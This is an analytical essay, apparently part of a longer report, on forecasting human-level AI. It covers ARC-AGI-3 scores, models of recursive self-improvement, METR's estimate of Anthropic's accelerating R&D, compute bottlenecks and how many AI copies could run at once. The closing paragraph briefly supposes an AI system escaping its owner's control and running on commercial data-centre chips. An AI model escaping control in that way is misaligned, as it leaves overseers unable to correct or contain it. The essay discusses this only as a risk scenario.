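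How much this delays human-level AI depends on how well skill carries over from checkable work to other work. Some of it does carry over, since OpenAI's agents have also improved on real research tasks. If AI always stays a year or two behind on messy work, forecasts based on test scores are only a year or two too early. But if reinforcement learning never teaches good judgement about slow, ambiguous work, developers will need another way to train it, and we can't predict from trends in test scores when they will find one.

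### Exponential growth and slow deployment

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, an essay published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2017, Brooks listed as one of the sins the assumption that exponential growth will continue. It can stop at a physical limit, or when nobody wants to pay for more. The memory of an iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Doubling every year after that would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but no iPhone on sale when he wrote had more than 256.

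Another sin is to underestimate how long new technology takes to spread. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) distinguishes four speeds that he thinks forecasters confuse. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build within months. Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware longer. A technology needs more than fifty years of use at scale to reshape the economy.

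Only the speed of research affects when somebody will build human-level AI. If human-level AI needs an idea that researchers are just starting on, Brooks's rule implies a solid demonstration between about 2036 and 2046. But the idea may already be well advanced. Brooks predicted in 2018 that researchers had already published papers on AI's next big thing, and he was right, because the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models came out in 2017.

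When a reader asked whether these periods are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake in all of his examples. He has missed at least one exception. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, growth of about 38% a year that he admits he didn't foresee. A long run of exponential growth doesn't guarantee more of it, but forecasting takes more than doubting every such run. AI's trends can be checked against the supply of money, chips and power that they depend on.

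Brooks has graded his 2018 predictions every year. In January 2026 he concluded that they had held up pretty well, and that overall he had been a little too optimistic. This is a better record than most enthusiasts have, but his scoring makes it look stronger than it is. Most of his predictions are that something won't happen before a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it counts as correct even if the event happens fifty years after it. He expects to mark his predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong" in the 2030s, although he now considers them wildly optimistic.

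His predictions about AI software are also harder to score than those about cars and rockets. He expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, although they are a form of deep learning. His record is good evidence that machines in the physical world arrive late, but much weaker evidence about AI that works on a computer.

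### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure intelligence separately from memorized skill. He argued that skill at a known task reveals little about a system's intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data. He thought a test should instead measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first two versions of the test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

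Version 2 of the ARC-AGI benchmark came out in March 2025, when the best models scored under 5%. Grok 4 reached about 16% that July, GPT-5.2 Pro about 54% in December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think about 85% in February 2026.

Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model loses credit for taking more actions than the baseline, so it can't score well by trying everything. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%.

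In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it tested the model with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. Astra's scores depended on the harness and on how much reasoning ARC Prize let the model do:

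| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. With the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because without reasoning it puts more of its working into the notes, which it keeps.

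The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, not the 99.9% that many reports used.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI had already argued in July that a test should use the settings its customers get. The 62.7% is better for comparing companies' models, while the 99.9% is better for judging what Astra can do in practice, since the adapter gives it no hints about the games. Even the lower score is above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, although the two figures may not cover the same games.

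ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few actions. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched version 3 that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. Developers can also practise on the public games, so some of the gain may be specific to this kind of puzzle.

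### Which objections remain

Astra's results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only repeat or recombine what they have memorized. They also weaken the argument about memory for tasks that fit into one long session, because saved reasoning and summaries were enough for a model to learn a new game. But learning within a session is different from improving at a job over several years, and people learn from far less text than these models see in training. Continual learning therefore remains a serious gap, though engineers may be able to work around it.

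Success at a game on a small grid is no evidence that a robot can help someone out of bed, so Moravec's paradox still applies to physical work. The objection about easily checked tests also still applies, because a program can immediately check whether a player has finished a level. Brooks's evidence on deployment is a reason to expect human-level AI to change the economy slowly, whenever it arrives. His warning about exponential growth applies mainly to forecasts that ignore the cost of continuing that growth.

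The remaining objections are much stronger reasons to doubt that AI will soon be able to do every intellectual job than to doubt that the automated coder will arrive soon. Programming happens entirely on a computer, and a programmer can test much of the work within minutes.

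## Whether AI can speed up its own development

If AI takes over programming before other intellectual work, it will also take over part of the work of building AI. Each model could then help its developer produce the next one sooner, and the next one could help more. This process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, and that people would then never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine let them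 control it.

The argument doesn't establish how fast this would go. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each machine works twice as fast as the one before. If each design is also twice as hard as the last, every generation takes a year. If each design is four times as hard as the last, the second takes two years and the third takes four. An explosion happens only if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them.

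### The debate over how sudden it would be

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a single project's AI to become far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours. One of his reasons was that human evolution showed how a modest change in design can enormously increase ability. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only people have science. He also argued that science and writing had made people more capable without changing their brains, whereas an AI could redesign the part of itself that does the designing. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If that average had been a tenth of a percent lower, the reaction would have died out.

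Hanson agreed that growth could become very fast. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would make it double every three weeks to three months. But he didn't believe one project could reach that rate of growth alone. He thought a capable mind needs a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that firms buy or copy most of these from each other, so rivals advance together.

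So far Hanson has been right that no developer would pull far ahead of its rivals, since several companies have stayed within months of each other. Yudkowsky was closer on whether each skill has to be developed separately, because one general training method has produced systems that can translate, program and do mathematics.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that the feedback would build up gradually. He expected someone to build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it, and he expected companies to use the mediocre one because it would already be valuable. He thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading, because evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science. AI developers constantly try to make their systems more useful, so he thought they were less likely to leave a huge, easy improvement undiscovered.

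Christiano also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary, since doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, while at 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double.

Paul Christiano's latest forecast is much more urgent. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. His forecast is compatible with gradual feedback, because a process without jumps can still be very fast. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within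 a year, the takeoff would be fast by his own definition. It could still count as slow if factories and regulation held the economy back for several years afterwards.

### When each improvement takes less time than the last

Economists who model this feedback ask whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and r is the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r = 2, doubling all the research done so far would make the software four times as efficient.

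Suppose also that the hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to double 1/r times, which means growing by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling of efficiency requires growth by the same factor from a larger base, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one. But the software is now twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and get through research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

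2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, the extra speed cancels out the extra work and every doubling takes equally long. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
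|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 15 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, there would be infinitely many doublings in 55 months, because the doubling times would shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to how much useful work a chip can do. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall below 1, so the size of an intelligence explosion depends on how long r stays above 1 as well as on its starting value. Progress could still be fast with r below 1, because companies keep adding chips.

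In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used starting values of r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one once it took over AI research, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would make the feedback fade.

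The estimates vary so much partly because nobody has a good measure of research effort. Suppose AI software becomes three times as efficient every year (about 1.6 doublings). If cumulative effort grows 2.5-fold a year (about 1.3 doublings), r is 1.2. If effort grows fourfold (2 doublings), r is 0.8, and the forecast changes from acceleration to slowdown. A researcher who counts only staff will find slower growth in effort than one who also counts the computing power used in experiments. If the growth in experiments caused much of the past progress, counting only staff gives too high a value for r.

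### Whether a shortage of chips would limit research

AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, and experiments need chips. The main objection to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is that a million extra automated researchers would have no extra chips for their experiments. They would have to share the existing ones, and running the researchers themselves might leave fewer chips for experiments.

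Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If it is below 1, research speed has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. Under the standard formula, with labour and computing power given equal weight at the start, the ceiling is

2^(σ / (1 − σ))

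times the original speed, where σ is the elasticity. Unlimited free researchers could therefore speed up research by at most 1.2 times if σ is 0.2, 2 times if it is 0.5, 5 times if it is 0.7 and 512 times if it is 0.9. Small differences just below 1 matter enormously.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as the relative cost of the two changed. The first version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace computing power. The second assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and gave −0.10. An elasticity can't really be negative, so this is best read as roughly zero, meaning labour can't replace computing power at all.

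The two results have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion, and four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between them. The companies also never had vastly more researchers without extra chips, which is the situation the model has to predict.

One reply is that the second version of the objection may not apply when hardware is fixed. Experiments had to grow because companies kept training larger models on more chips. If the number of chips stops growing, the largest training run can't use more physical computing power, so experiments don't have to grow. More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments of a given quality. Better researchers could get more out of each experiment by choosing it more carefully, testing the idea on a small model first and stopping when the result is clear.

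These replies are plausible, but some ideas work only at large scale, so small experiments can't reveal them. The best evidence would come from a company where AI had greatly increased research labour while computing power kept growing at its old rate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had a chance to look for this in 2026, in the study that led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

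Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, histories of its training efficiency, and figures on computing power, headcount and code. METR interviewed about fifteen staff members. METR got most of the data it asked for, but Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most of the METR staff on the project came to share this view, though some disagreement remained.

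The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. The estimate therefore depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can test.

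METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would speed up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Lifland and colleagues used this figure.

The timing is consistent with this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the speed-up seems to have begun around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. One researcher said people could find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. AI still contributes mostly by helping people in this way rather than by doing research alone,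 although METR saw signs that its independent work would soon matter more.

METR found no evidence that Anthropic would run short of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments within the next twelve months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible limits had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the limits from the public version, so outsiders can't tell what changed.

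### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the basis for the 80%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, and he acknowledged that the information is also commercially valuable. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

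The published part of the evidence is sensitive to how METR analysed it. According to Bot Mutiny, the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

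The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, by a different argument. According to 80,000 Hours, he points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. If he is right, that jump accounts for part of the apparent speed-up in the trend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it could publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies. He had expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

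Another possible cause is the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models. These models showed an initial jump, then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. About half of METR's baseline period falls before February 2025, when Anthropic released its first reasoning model. Some of the doubling may therefore reflect a shift from the slower trend to the faster one, which could have happened without any help from AI.

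Reports from Anthropic's staff do little to settle the cause. In informal Slack polls, people who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day by spring 2026, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

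Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold productivity gain would require AI to help Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that the company's AI had reached this level.

Even a true 12-fold gain in labour would make research only 2.5 times as fast under the formula for substitution with an elasticity of 0.7. Staff could therefore be right that they are far more productive, even if the company's results suggest a much smaller gain.

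Anthropic had set itself a threshold for this speed-up of two years of progress in one year. When it reached that point, it planned to have much stronger security and to monitor everything happening in its own AI development. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

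Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed this threshold. The statement is more credible because it commits the company to costly precautions. But fast progress also appeals to investors, so the company had something to gain by making it.

The evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is fairly strong. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, and the share due to AI is a guess that outsiders can't examine. With Ord's figure of 1.4 and METR's 80%, AI makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which would still be a real contribution but a much smaller one than 1.7.

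### What a speed-up says about an explosion

A company can double its pace of AI development without starting an intelligence explosion, because the speed-up might happen only once, with progress then continuing steadily at the new rate. An explosion requires each gain in ability to produce a further gain at least as quickly as the last one did. In the model above, this has to happen without extra hardware.

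*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence about the first link, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores brought a large increase in useful labour. He considers it weaker evidence about the third, because some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve for a given amount of effort.

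The limit on computing power affects the middle link. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of the objection, in which extra labour makes almost no difference. A rough calculation supports him. At the growth rates used earlier in the brain-based forecasts, software accounts for about 40% of progress and computing power for the rest. If AI adds 0.7 to an overall rate of 1, all from software, the software part has to rise from 0.4 to 1.1, which is 2.75 times as fast. For the ceiling to be that high, the elasticity has to be at least 0.6, or at least 0.46 using Ord's estimate. Both are well above the figure of about zero from Whitfill and Wu's second model.

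This doesn't show that labour could replace computing power indefinitely. An elasticity of 0.7 would be consistent with everything METR saw, but would still prevent research from ever becoming more than five times as fast. Davidson accepts that a shortage of chips could start to matter later, and thinks this was always the most plausible form of the objection. He also warns that many new algorithms may be useful only in larger training runs. If so, software progress would slow once companies could no longer make their runs larger.

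Davidson concludes that METR's assessment is a strong reason to expect AI to take over AI research sooner, and a moderate reason to expect an explosion once it does. In a later version of the post, he adds that the speed-up might come from better coding help than he expected rather than better research ability, which would make it weaker evidence about the harder parts of AI research.

### Evidence from real research

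METR says one reason its estimate may be too high is that the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's time horizons with OpenAI's real research tasks. His comparison also suggests that AI is improving more slowly at messier work, at least when 80% reliability is required.

Both findings could be true. Naam used almost no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published enough detail, so he and METR were mostly looking at different companies. A high failure rate also matters less when a person supervises the work. If an agent can try ten ideas overnight and a researcher can quickly recognise the two good results, the agent speeds up research even though it usually fails. But the agent can't run the research alone, because its errors would build up with nobody to catch them. The model with r assumes that AI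 does all the research, and Naam's evidence suggests that this is further away than METR's doubling might imply.

AI seems to be better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones are worth doing or interpreting the results, but Anthropic's own figures suggest that this is changing quickly. Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish early in 2026, but about a quarter of it by August, with people supervising. The remaining work is probably harder to automate, so this pace may not continue. And as in Kwa's model, people limit the speed of research as long as they have to do some essential part of it. With three quarters of the work automated, research would be only four times as fast.

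### The odds before 2029

Forecasters who know this evidence well still disagree about what it implies. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo discussed it with Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Stockfish study and now works at Google DeepMind. Patel says they mainly disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%.

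Erdil's own wording in the episode was slightly more sceptical. He gave a 10% to 20% chance that, over the next three years, AI would keep improving itself through many factors of ten, on roughly fixed computing power and data, until it achieved something like ten years of progress in six months. He said the evidence so far wasn't enough to make this likely.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he allows that it could happen in 2028 or 2029. He also thinks it more likely than not that progress will accelerate a lot after that. The chance of both is the product of the two probabilities. If he gave an 80% chance of full automation before 2029 and a 65% chance of an explosion soon afterwards, the chance of both would be 52%. Someone who agreed with him about automation but thought an explosion only 25% likely to follow would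 get 20%, the same as Erdil.

Erdil also expects automation to take longer. His median date for full automation, which may cover more than AI research, is 2040. Both men thought the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that even the lower one was high enough that governments needed a plan. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

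## How many copies could run at once

Once AI can do the work of researchers or other office workers, its effect on that work depends on how many copies its owner can run. Duplicating the model's file costs almost nothing, so hardware limits the number of copies. Most estimates are based on how many copies the hardware used to train the model could run once training ends, since the developer must have had that hardware.

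### The basic formula

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, while writing a token takes about 2N. Training costs three times as much per token because the model has to make a prediction, which takes 2N operations, and then calculate how to adjust every parameter, which takes about 4N more. Hardware that finished the training in T seconds performed 6ND/T operations per second. Dividing this by 2N gives the number of tokens per second that the same hardware could write:

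(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

The number of copies that could run at once on the hardware used for training doesn't depend on the model's size. A bigger model takes more computing power to run, but training it on the same data in the same time also takes proportionally more hardware.

With D = 15 trillion tokens and T = 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the hardware could generate about 5.8 million tokens a second. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second, or 450 words a minute, about 580,000 copies could run at once.

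Tom Davidson used this method for GPT-4 and got about 300,000 copies. He expected ten times as many with each new generation of models, assuming each would have ten times the parameters and training data of the last. The extra parameters make no difference in the formula, so the increase comes entirely from the data, as long as training takes no longer than before.

### Memory and long contexts

The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at writing text as they are at training, but they usually aren't. During training, the whole text is available in advance, so chips can process thousands of tokens together. When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, and the chips must read the model's parameters from memory for each one. A server running one copy would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. Companies therefore run many copies together, so that the chips read the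 parameters once and use them for every copy's next token.

Each copy also needs its own KV cache, a record of its context that saves it from reprocessing everything it has already read. Copies with different contexts can't share this record, and it grows with every token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* treats the time for each step as the longer of the time spent on arithmetic and the time spent reading from memory.

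Take the invented model with 100 billion parameters again. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 10¹⁵ operations per second, holds 80 gigabytes and can read 3.35 terabytes a second. If each chip sustained 40% of its top speed, about 2,900 of them could have trained the model in 90 days. Eight chips can hold one set of the parameters, with 440 gigabytes left for the copies' contexts. Suppose each token of context takes up a third of a megabyte, roughly what Meta's Llama 3 70B needs. Then the 2,900 chips can run this many copies:

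| Context of each copy | Copies that fit | Tokens per second for each copy | Equivalent number of copies at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 480,000 | 12 | 580,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 48,000 | 42 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 4,800 | 42 | 20,000 |

The basic formula is right for short contexts, where arithmetic is the limit. With longer contexts, memory runs out first. An agent that has read a few dozen files of source code can easily need 100,000 tokens, which lowers the estimate from 580,000 copies to 20,000. Newer designs compress the record and can recover much of the loss. Companies can also move an idle copy's record to cheaper memory until the copy needs it again.

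### Sparse models, reasoning and reinforcement learning

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N in both parts of the formula is the number of parameters used per token, so it still cancels. The estimate can go wrong when someone takes the training compute from one source and the parameter count from another. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.76 trillion parameters but uses perhaps a tenth of them for each token, so an estimate based on all 1.76 trillion would give about a tenth of the correct number of copies.

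All of a sparse model still has to fit into memory. If the example model used 100 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, its file would take 2,000 gigabytes. Spreading it over 64 chips would leave 49 gigabytes per chip for contexts instead of 55, which would reduce the number of copies by only about a tenth.

Reasoning matters much more. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving a short answer, and an agent may attempt a task several times and keep the best result. If a system needs ten times as many tokens per task, the same hardware can complete only a tenth as many tasks.

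Reinforcement learning raises the estimate because it adds training compute without making the model larger. A developer who still wants to finish in 90 days then needs more hardware, which can later run more copies. Hardware that performed C operations in T seconds of training can generate C/(2NT) tokens a second with a model that uses N parameters per token, so a small model with a lot of training allows more copies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. If a training run as large as Grok 4's produced a model that used only 100 billion parameters per token, the basic estimate would be 32 million copies.

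The next table applies the corrections to the example one after another.

| Correction | Effect | Copies, at 10 tokens of useful work per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 580,000 |
| Contexts of 100,000 tokens | ÷ 29 | 20,000 |
| Sparse model with a trillion parameters | ÷ 1.1 | 18,000 |
| Ten times as many tokens for the same work | ÷ 10 | 1,800 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the training compute | × 2 | 3,600 |

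The final figure is for twice as many chips, so the number of copies per chip has fallen from 200 to about 0.6. If we assume short contexts and brief answers but keep the reinforcement learning, the estimate for the same hardware is more than a million copies. The example cluster is also small by current standards. At 0.6 copies per chip, a company with 500,000 H100s could run about 300,000 copies.

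### Published estimates

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky bases his estimate on Cotra's brain-based framework rather than on tokens. He assumes that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computation used for training could then run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which Karnofsky describes as several hundred million copies running for a year each. If training took only 100 days, the same hardware could run more than a billion copies at once. However, the central estimate in Cotra's report for the computation needed to run the system is ten times the figure Karnofsky chose, and using it would divide the number of copies by ten.

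devrandom's *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses measured speeds instead. An H100 can write about 2,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, and Meta's training cluster had about 24,000 of these chips. At 40 tokens a second for each copy, they could run 1.2 million copies. But Meta was also using clusters of this size to train a model with about 400 billion parameters, and the 70-billion model would have needed the whole cluster for only about a week. If the speed falls in proportion to the model's size, the cluster could run about 210,000 copies of the larger model. The post does demand four times as many tokens per second as Davidson, which makes its estimate more cautious in that respect.

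The best-known large figure comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's older A100 chips by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. A dollar bought about 33,000 GPT-4 Turbo tokens at the time, so these chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. This gives nearly 200 million human-equivalents, or 100 million if half the chips are needed for experiments.

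Aschenbrenner's result depends heavily on that speed of thought. At Davidson's 10 tokens a second, six times as fast, his 100 million falls to about 17 million. People type about 52 words a minute and read about 238, so the same stream of tokens from the 2,900 chips in the basic example could match 5 million typists or 1.1 million readers. None of these speeds measures how much work a person gets done. Aschenbrenner also assumed that the cost per token of the best models would stay roughly constant as they improved, because GPT-4 had become cheaper than GPT-3 was at its release.

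Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, popularised the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeats his 2024 definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026): the hardware that trained the model can run millions of instances, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expected clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027. He also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people. That would correspond to two million copies working at 25 times human speed, though he doesn't show a calculation.

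AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gets a similar total, with about a million copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. The copies would run mostly on specialised inference chips and use only 6% of the leading company's computing power. The forecast assigns 35% to the experiments the copies would run and 20% to generating training data.

| Estimate | Hardware | Assumption about each copy | Result |
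|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 copies |
| devrandom | 24,000 H100s | 40 tokens a second, 70 billion parameters | 1.2 million copies |
| Cold Takes | The computation for a 10³⁰ FLOP training run | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Aschenbrenner | Tens of millions of A100-equivalents, half of them for experiments | A person thinks at 100 tokens a minute | 100 million human-equivalents |
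| Amodei | The model's training cluster, around 2027 | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions of copies |
| AI 2027 | 6% of the leading company's computing power, end of 2027 | 50 times human speed | 1 million copies |

Forecasters disagree mostly because they assume different amounts of hardware and differ on what counts as one copy or one person. Most also assume that a token from the AI is worth about as much as a token of human thought, the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

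### Counting the world's chips

An estimate of how many copies could run at once may need to count more than the developer's training cluster, because in a compute overhang most of the hardware that could run human-level AI may belong to others. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* counts all the computing power in the world, including home computers.

He argues that a company whose AI can do any remote job will earn more from an hour of chip time than other customers can, so it can outbid them for space in commercial data centres and use the profits to rent more. The same chips could end up running human-level AI if someone steals the file, the system escapes its owner's control, or a rival develops something equivalent. If two companies with such systems bid against each other, the data centre's chips will run human-level AI whichever company wins.

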